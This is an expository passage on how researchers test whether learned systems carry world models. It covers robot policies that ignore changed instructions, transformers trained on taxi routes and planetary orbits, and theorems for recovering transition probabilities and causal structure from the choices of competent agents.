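Jiang and colleagues asked for objects that were present, because a robot whose target is missing has no good action available and may never have been trained on such a case. They used ten LIBERO scenes with six objects each. Every scene had a usual target, such as the ketchup. They kept the scene and the robot's starting position the same and changed one noun in the instruction, so that "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk was visible and within reach, and had appeared in the training set.

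They tested two vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video frames. They also ran the first two on a real robot in six scenes. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Policy | Setting | Went for new target | Completed new task | Went for old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
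| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

In simulation, the arms went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the new one in 0.5% to 13.0%. They usually finished the old task, so clumsiness doesn't explain the result. Learning to predict video didn't help, since both world-action models went for the new target in fewer than 2% of trials.

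A little information theory makes the cause clearer. Let S be the scene, L the instruction and T the correct target. If each scene always goes with one target, then

H(T | S) = 0

which means that someone who knows the scene has no remaining uncertainty about the target. The instruction can't reduce an uncertainty of zero, so a policy that looks only at the scene can match the demonstrations perfectly. However, the instruction also fixed the target, so a policy that looked only at the words could have chosen the right object every time too. The training data alone therefore don't explain why all four policies preferred the scene.

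### The effect of random sentences

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that these robots do not ignore language. They replaced either the nouns in an instruction or the whole instruction with random words. Their templates can produce sentences such as "The rusty lamp is resting next to the wolf." They counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the original task. The table compares two groups of LIBERO tasks, again in percentages.

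| Policy | Object: original | Object: random nouns | Object: random sentence | Goal: original | Goal: random nouns | Goal: random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 52.8 | 97.5 | 75.2 | 4.0 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 92.6 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 61.4 | 12.0 |

Random sentences reduced success by far the most in the Goal tasks. Yardımcı (2026) mentions in *Heed* that all ten Goal tasks take place in one scene, which explains this result. If the tasks are equally common, the picture leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about which one to do, and only the instruction can remove it. A policy could not have learned these tasks without using the words. A robot that chose among the ten at random would succeed 10% of the time, and the four policies succeeded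 4% to 12% of the time with random sentences.

Substituting random nouns did less harm, perhaps partly because some instructions didn't change. For instance, Jiang and colleagues' list of replaceable nouns doesn't include "stove", so "turn on the stove" stayed the same.

In the Object tasks, where the scene is enough to identify the target, random sentences still cut success to between 49% and 87%, while random nouns left it at 83% or more. The policies were evidently sensitive to the wording. They may have needed a sentence of the familiar form, regardless of which object it named, or an odd sentence may disrupt a network that has never processed one like it. The gibberish result in *LIBERO-PRO* is consistent with this, because a policy that succeeds on about half or more of its trials after a random sentence will produce many trials in which the sentence seems to have had no effect.

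Jiang and colleagues also examined how instructions affect the movements each network is preparing. They applied the network's own output step to its intermediate layers and compared the results with those from the original instruction. Random sentences changed the planned movements most, followed by the name of another visible object, then the name of something not in the scene. They used one successful run per policy. They also measured only the size of the change, so the planned movement could have shifted a lot without shifting towards the milk.

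Even in the Goal tasks, the policies used language only briefly. Yardımcı gave GR00T N1.7 one Goal instruction and replaced it partway through with another that the robot could still carry out. The policy completed the new task in 96 of 2,160 episodes, and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. π0.5 completed the new task in 18 of 2,160. When the instruction did not change, the same GR00T N1.7 policy completed its task in 81 or 82 episodes out of 100.

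GR00T N1.7 completed only the new task in 123 of 360 episodes when the instruction changed after a tenth of the time the first task usually takes, but in only 15 when it changed after a quarter. This is probably because the arm's position becomes a second cue once the arm starts to move. An arm halfway to the stove is nearly always doing a stove task, and the instruction never changes during an ordinary demonstration, so the policy can copy the rest of the movement without using the instruction.

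### Target information inside the networks

The new target's name might also get lost inside the network. To check this, Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which object the instruction named from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, averaged over the positions of the instruction's words. They used 60 combinations of scene and target in simulation and 36 from the real robot. The probes were almost always right on cases not used to fit them, both before and after fine-tuning.

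The probes would succeed even if the network only carried the object's name forward, because the instructions differed only in that name and the probes read the internal states at the places where it had entered the network. So we can conclude that the policies kept the name, but not that they had connected "milk" with the milk in the camera image.

One example suggests that they had not. These networks are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each part of the input draw on the others. Jiang and colleagues changed π0.5's target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce and examined which part of the image the words for the target drew on. Attention from those words stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

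Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the movements through attention. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot, and only 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, the shares ranged from about 12% to 23%. Jiang and colleagues consider these contributions weak, but a small share can still have a large effect, because a single word can determine which of six objects to pick up even if much of the remaining calculation concerns the arm's position. On RoboTwin, random sentences cut π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%.

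Jiang and colleagues also compared the networks before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's internal states clustered by the object named in the instruction. Afterwards, the states in the middle layers clustered by scene instead. In both policies, the scene accounted for more of the variation in the states after fine-tuning, and the target for less. We would expect this if fine-tuning on scenes with one target each had taught the networks to rely on the scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of the failure, which would require altering these states and seeing whether the arm changes course.

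### Taxi routes and street maps

Systems that learn to predict the next item in a sequence can have the same problem. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "N, NE, E", and the models learned to predict the next move. One training set contained shortest routes, another routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third random walks.

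All three models' top predictions were legal turns almost 100% of the time. On new trips, the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97% of the time, but this does not prove that it had a street map.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a system has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

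Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. A model with an accurate map should treat the two routes alike and would score 1. The models trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map they drew from those looked much more like Manhattan.

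The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes on only 69% of rides when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, meaning that a random legal turn replaced the model's choice. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, so roughly 0.99³⁸, or 68%, of rides would have had no detour. A single detour therefore seems to have usually been enough to make the model fail. By contrast, 74% of the random-walk model's routes were still valid when the chance of a detour was 75% per turn.

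In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal states that the taxi was there at least 90% of the time, and a probe for where each street leads was right in 89% of cases. They also altered the internal state when the taxi was one move from its destination, making it match a different intersection that was also one move away but in another direction. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model usually chose the move that would have been correct from the new position.

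Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to the model losing track of its position. The model stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a ride, if the destination is still far off, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for a wrong intersection can replace it. Training rarely covered this situation because training rides typically began nine moves from their destination, compared with 32 for the test trips. When the team strengthened the correct position signal throughout a ride, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the test with two routes rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

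Vafa and colleagues' tests therefore led to the wrong diagnosis of this model. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the stricter test and could read the correct intersection from the model's states after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Bad behaviour, like good behaviour, can have several explanations. Here, the model had an accurate map but unreliable tracking, which produced routes like those a bad map would produce.

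In the models trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively, by the same measure. (A probe in the 2024 study named the right intersection in over 90% of examples, but that figure is an average over positions in rides, not the share of intersections that pass a threshold.) These models did have an internal compass that encoded the direction of the destination and influenced their turns. On streets as regular as much of Manhattan's, a compass and some familiarity with common routes may be enough to find the shortest path without much of a map.

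### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also apply to problems unrelated to orbits. A system that predicts orbits well could be doing either kind of calculation.

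Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for). To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they invented the inductive bias probe. A system's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in one way instead of another. Unlike the probes described so far, this one doesn't read internal states. It looks at how a model generalises when it learns something new:

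1. Choose a world model to test for, and write φ(x) for the state that it assigns to an input x. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained model on each dataset D, which gives a prediction rule m_D.
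4. Apply all the copies to the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs in the same state get the same answers, and whether inputs in different states tend to get different ones.

For answers of 0 or 1, the last step uses two quantities:

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures how well the model respects states, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes them. Both are needed because a model that answers 1 to everything gets a perfect R-IB without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both metrics so that a score of 0 means the model does no better than an uninformative one, and 1 is perfect.

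Suppose an agent moves along a line of five positions, starting at the first. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both bring it to the second position. One test gives each position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tunes a model on 100 labelled sequences. If the model extends the labels by position, it should give these two sequences the same label whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on. If it uses something else, such as the last move, it will often give them different labels. A transformer whose predicted moves on this line were always legal scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

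For orbits, where states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with a simple model that had direct access to the true state. Unlike that model, the transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different nonsensical formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times for the simple model that was given the true state, so it could find the law when the predictions followed it.

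Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from the first half of 2025. The models had to fill in missing values from a few examples, without being told the values were forces, and mostly did badly. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

The models may have learned to group states by which next moves are legal. Transformers trained on games of the board game Othello make legal moves 99.9% of the time, but in the inductive bias probe they tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. The score for distinguishing states was 0.46 for such pairs, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Training rewarded only prediction of the next move, so separating boards that allow the same moves would have done little to improve the model's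 performance. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi model, which represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar patterns but also distinguishes the individual intersections.

A model can encode the state of the board and still score poorly on the inductive bias probe, because the probe measures which distinctions the model relies on when it has few examples. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer on a larger dataset to identify which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training. The Othello transformer had evidently learned a good deal about the board.

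The orbit result also depended on how the researchers presented the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. Before training, the symbols for two neighbouring positions were no more alike than any other two. Training only partly fixed this, and a linear probe for position reached an R² of 0.86. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

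Liu and colleagues gave transformers ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. In their simulations, Newton's law gives the next position approximately from the last two:

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ − (Δt)² rᵢ/|rᵢ|³

Here rᵢ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step i, Δt is the time between steps, and the last term is the effect of gravity. When the model could use only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse's dimensions with an R² of about 0.9. When the model could use 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse's dimensions.

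The model that saw more past positions also made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Someone choosing the more accurate model would therefore have chosen the one whose method resembled Kepler's. These results come from probes, though, and don't establish that the network calculates with force. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the force depends on position alone, so a network that encodes position precisely is already close to encoding force.

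### Would broader training data remove these failures?

All these systems trained on fairly narrow data, so broader data might fix them. For the robots, there is now good evidence that the right data can. Yardımcı describes a project called Wormhole, whose developers generated examples of instructions that change partway through a task. In these examples, a scripted controller moved the arm towards the new goal and then returned control to the policy. After training on them, π0.5's success at following late switches rose from about 1% to between 85% and 92%. So this kind of network can learn to follow late switches. π0.5 had failed because its original training examples, unlike the new ones, did not require it to keep using the instruction.

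Adding more data of the same kind seems to help much less than changing the data. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on nearly shortest taxi routes, using more than ten times as much data as they had for shortest routes and a model about 17 times as large. It did no better on the test with two routes. The model with the accurate map was trained on random walks, which visit intersections in all sorts of orders. However, the random-walk set was also three times as large as the set of nearly shortest routes, so its variety may not fully explain the result. Liu and colleagues found that with 7,000 symbols per coordinate, extra data brought diminishing improvements in a model's representation of position, while cutting the number of symbols to 128 improved it dramatically.

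Varied early training doesn't guarantee much either, because narrow fine-tuning can undo its benefits. π0.5 had more varied training than π0 and did better when objects were moved. On LIBERO's Goal tasks with objects in new positions, it succeeded 38% of the time, while π0 and OpenVLA never succeeded. Yet after fine-tuning, π0.5 went for the old target in 86.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials.

Vo and colleagues respond to this by using a separate vision-language model, instead of the policy, to find the object named in the instruction and hide the rest of the scene. They report that this makes robots considerably better at ignoring clutter and refusing requests for absent objects. Yardımcı proposes keeping a single policy, but switching instructions within a scene and rewarding the policy only for carrying out the current one. A policy that ignored the words would then earn the reward only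 by chance. He has not yet tested whether this works.

Any of these remedies requires someone to notice the second cue and find cases where it leads to the wrong answer. This is easy enough with robots, since an engineer can put the milk next to the ketchup and ask for either, but it is harder with orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it was so small, and Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet around a fixed sun. Every orbit in both training sets was therefore an ellipse, so a model that had learned only to fit ellipses would have got all of them right.

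## When can behaviour alone reveal what an agent has learned about its world?

The more varied an agent's tasks are, the fewer shortcuts will work for all of them, and with enough tasks there may be no way to succeed without information about how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect for agents that can take any of a large set of goals as input. If such an agent succeeds often enough, an observer can work out the probability of each outcome of each action from the agent's choices alone, to within an error that the theorem specifies.

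The theorem bears on an old argument about whether an intelligent agent needs an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it does not, because the world is its own best model and an agent could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed the opposite in their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved only that a good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. By that standard, a regulator that did the same thing in every state could count as a model.

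### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem applies to a controlled Markov process. This is an environment with a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, fixed probabilities for which state s′ comes next:

P = P(next state is s′ | current state is s, action is a)

Suppose a robot arm is trying to pick up a wet ball. In state s, the ball is on the tray and the open gripper is around it. Action a closes the gripper, and in state s′ the gripper holds the ball. If the ball slips out 70% of the time, the probability P that action a leads from s to s′ is 0.3. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities for every combination of state, action and next state.

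The assumptions are that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent observes the state fully, and that it always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Every state must also be reachable from every other. This rules out irreversible events, such as an arm shattering a glass that can't be made whole again.

The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the sequence's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to consider how likely it is to succeed at each.

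An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent would repair the machine or reach the engineer 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent learned or how it works inside.

### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

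Suppose a researcher wants to find the 0.3 for the gripper from the robot's choices. She tells the robot to do one of two things:

- close the gripper now, then make ten attempts to pick up the ball, of which at most k succeed
- raise the arm now, then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed

The robot's first action commits it to one of the two goals. Whichever goal it chooses, it must then keep going back to the ball and closing the gripper. It can't influence how often the ball slips, so it can only choose the likelier goal at the start, and the researcher needs to see only that first action.

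The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances when P is 0.3:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Raise the arm |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Raise the arm |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Raise the arm |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Close the gripper |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Close the gripper |

The researcher can therefore recover the probability as follows:

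1. Choose a state, an action and an outcome, and a number of attempts m.
2. Give the robot the double goal with k = 0 and note its first action.
3. Increase k by one at a time until the robot first chooses "at most k". Call this value k*.
4. Estimate the probability as k*/m.
5. Repeat for every other combination of state, action and outcome.

Here k* is 3 and the estimate is 3/10, which is exactly right, but partly by luck. A perfect agent would switch at 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. More attempts would narrow this range. (The algorithm in the paper's appendix subtracts a half from k* before dividing, which makes little difference when m is large.)

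An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. It can choose "at most k" without breaking its failure rate only if

P(at most k successes) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

and the same condition applies to "more than k". With δ = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.47, so the robot in the example still has to switch at 3. With δ = 0.5 the threshold falls to one third, and the robot can choose either goal when k is 2 or 3. It may then switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

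### The error bound

Richens and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a random quantity is to fall far from its average, to prove that k* can't be far from the expected number of successes, mP:

|k* − mP| ≤ √( mP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) )

Each attempt involves two sub-goals, closing the gripper around the ball and getting the specified outcome. With the first action, m attempts make a goal of depth n = 2m + 1. Dividing by m and substituting gives the bound in the theorem, where P̂ is the estimate:

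|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at a goal depth of 101 (50 attempts). At a depth of 1,001 (500 attempts), the bound falls to about 0.024, roughly a third as large.

The bound also holds for agents that usually fail. With δ = 0.9, an agent needs to reach only a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet the error is still at most 0.22 at depth 101 and 0.07 at depth 1,001. Unless k is close to the expected number of successes, the wrong choice has almost no chance of working over hundreds of attempts, so an agent that made it would fall below even this low standard.

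For rare outcomes, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times P. An agent can therefore meet the standard without distinguishing an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts from one that never happens.

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only a small set of these goals. The goals in that set are still elaborate. For example, "at most three successes in ten attempts" stands for a list of 176 sequences of successes and failures. With 50 attempts, the two alternatives together cover about 10¹⁵ sequences.

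Assuming competence at these goals may also come too close to assuming the conclusion. After its first action, the robot only has to decide how to get back to the ball, so the double goal is in effect a question about a probability. A household robot could cook and clean well and still get such questions wrong. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be enough to determine a world model, but they haven't identified which everyday tasks would be enough.

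### An experiment with agents that break the assumption

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure, which compares successes in a row with failures in a row. In the gripper example, the researcher first asks for either one success or one failure, and the robot chooses failure because P is below a half. She then offers a choice between ten failures in a row, which have a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, and k successes in a row. One success has a chance of 0.3, two have 0.09 and three have 0.027, so the robot switches to the failures at three. The algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point, as before, and solves P²·⁵ = (1 − P)¹⁰, which gives an estimate for P of about 0.28.

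The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

| Goal depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
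|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth and with every amount of experience. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee at that rate. The average error was still low for the more experienced agents. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%.

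Increasing the goal depth beyond about 100 hardly helped, probably because the procedure had by then recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes over 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, close to the error in the table.

These agents all planned with an explicit model they had built from experience. The algorithm had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a model from choices. But it doesn't test the more interesting case, an agent that learned to act without anyone building a model into it.

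### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns agents whose goals must all come true at the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its behaviour does not narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability.

To see why, suppose the robot can reach for the ball with its left or right gripper, and always uses the left one when told to be holding the ball at the next step. If the robot is optimal, this choice shows that the left gripper is at least as likely to succeed as the right, but not how likely either is to succeed. The probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, 0.02 and 0.01, or exactly equal. The deeper goals avoid this problem because both alternatives depend on the same unknown probability, so the point at which the agent switches between them reveals that probability. Even a goal of depth three, which involves only one attempt,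 reveals whether the probability is above or below a half.

A comparison still provides information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an agent with only one long-term objective reveals about its environment.

 

The paper's central result is that, for almost any environment and any reward that isn't the same in every state, exactly one policy is optimal, and that each possible policy is optimal in an equally large share of environments. Someone who knows the reward, starts with no idea which environment it is and then learns the optimal policy gains

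(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. An environment of that size can have up to 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so a single objective leaves nearly all of the detail open.

### Chance and partial observation

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

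For agents that act at random, δ must be below a half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" achieves the goal half the time whatever the probabilities are, so it always has at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about those probabilities. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the likelier goal whenever the two chances are far enough apart, and the researcher looks for the k at which its preference changes. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't act at random. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.12 with 50 attempts and 0.032 with 500, compared with 0.075 and 0.024 for non-random agents.

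The result for partial observation holds even if all states look the same to the agent. A robot with a broken camera can move at random until it happens to close its gripper around the ball, and with no time limit it will eventually make all ten attempts. It may achieve the goal without detecting that it has. But it still has to make the right choice at the start, which requires information about how often the ball slips.

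This result requires the goals to refer to the true states of the world. If they referred only to what the robot observes, a robot with a broken camera could be optimal without any information about the ball. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than quick success, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

Cifuentes also proved that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents with δ below a half. Each goal needs just two alternatives, a run of successes and a run of failures, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

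### Checking that the agent is competent

All these results assume that the agent is competent. Suppose instead that the robot always chooses "at most k" because it takes whichever option comes first in the instruction. The procedure then gives k* = 0 and an estimate of 0. This estimate is wrong, since the gripper holds the ball 30% of the time, but every choice the robot made would have been right if the ball always slipped.

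*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. So a researcher who looks only for a model that makes sense of the agent's choices may find a false one.

They also proved that if goals can be arbitrarily deep, no fixed limit below 1 holds for an imperfect agent's failure rate, at least when the agent's actions depend only on the goal and the current state. This is compatible with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it means that we can't get ever more accurate estimates from such an agent just by using deeper goals.

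Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent one transition at a time. For transitions that pass, they prove a different bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is 0.037 at n = 101, half the earlier figure. At n = 1,001 it is 0.032, worse than the earlier 0.024, because the second term doesn't shrink as n grows. The new bound is better mainly for agents that rarely fail.

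In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. Agents planned nearly optimal routes to the key and door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

To use the test, the researcher must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. She could try to measure the agent's competence by letting it pursue the goals, but then she would see how often the ball slips and could estimate the probability from that. The procedure is therefore not much use for learning about the gripper. The theorem is valuable for what it implies about agents that we have other reasons to think are competent.

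Failure is hard to interpret too. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can take one of three actions. The agent's model wrongly predicts that no action leads to a reward, and its search considers only the first two actions. It always takes the first, which leads to no reward. If the second action leads to the reward, a better model would have solved the problem. If only the third does, the agent would have missed the reward even with a perfect model. The agent never tries either action, so we can't tell which case is true however long we watch it.

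### Goals, beliefs and rationality

In these procedures, the researcher knows the agent's goal and infers its environment. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher instead knows the environment and uses the agent's policy to infer the reward that the agent is pursuing. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions usually fit the same policy. Richens and colleagues note a parallel between the two problems. Fully determining a reward requires knowing the optimal policies for several environments, and fully determining an environment requires knowing the optimal policies for several goals.

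Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that if we know neither an agent's goal nor its model of the world, we can't recover both from its behaviour without further assumptions. For example, a robot that never enters the left-hand corridor may have no information about the charger there, or it may have that information but not need to charge. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the goal themselves, but this works only if the agent pursues the goal it is given. When Jiang and colleagues asked robots for the milk, most of them picked up the usual target instead. If we assumed those robots were trying to get the milk, we would have to conclude that they had very odd beliefs about where it was.

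The statistician Leonard Savage's representation theorem offers an older way to infer beliefs from choices. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms of rationality, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, given some set of probabilities. We can then treat those probabilities as the agent's beliefs, but they may have nothing to do with the real world. Richens and colleagues point out that we may even be able to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random, which it can do without learning anything about its environment.

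Savage's theorem assumes that the agent is rational, and it recovers the agent's beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent is competent, and they recover the true probabilities to within the error bound. The same algorithm can also recover the agent's own model, but only on the assumption that the agent has one and that its choices are nearly optimal according to it. If the robot switches at 3 out of 10, the estimate is 0.3 under either assumption. Which assumption is true determines whether that number describes the gripper or the robot's beliefs about the gripper.

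### Agents that adapt to changes in their environment

Some knowledge of the world goes beyond transition probabilities. For example, smoke and fire go together, but making smoke with a machine doesn't start a fire. A causal model includes this information, so it can predict the effects of changing one part of the world from outside.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that agents need such information to cope with enough changes. In their set-up, the agent makes a single decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and the environment. A researcher can fix, shift or flip any variable in the environment, change variables at random with chosen probabilities, or hide some of the agent's inputs. Each time, she tells the agent what she has changed and observes its new policy. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below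 the best possible one.

If the regret is always zero, then for almost all such problems the agent's policies reveal the whole causal structure behind the score, along with the exact probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but not its average. If the regret is small, the recovered model has errors roughly proportional to it and may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out policies with low regret.

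The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. We can add numbers to a simple version of Levine's example, in which an agent chooses between two treatments. Suppose drug B cures 30% of patients, and drug A cures an unknown share q of patients with a hidden condition and nobody else. The researcher sets the share of patients with the condition to α and tells the agent its value. Drug A cures more patients when αq exceeds 0.3. If the agent switches to drug A at α = 0.5, q must be 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Richens and Everitt's algorithm combines many such switching points to work backwards from the score through all the variables that affect it.

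The theorem doesn't cover cases where the agent's decision changes the part of the environment that its score depends on, which excludes most of what robots do. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an online commentary, objects that real agents have to detect changes with their own senses, whereas the theorem's agents are told about them. One of the paper's authors agreed that this was unnatural, but replied that coping with a change is harder for an agent that hasn't been told about it. An agent that copes without being told must therefore also have learned the causal model.

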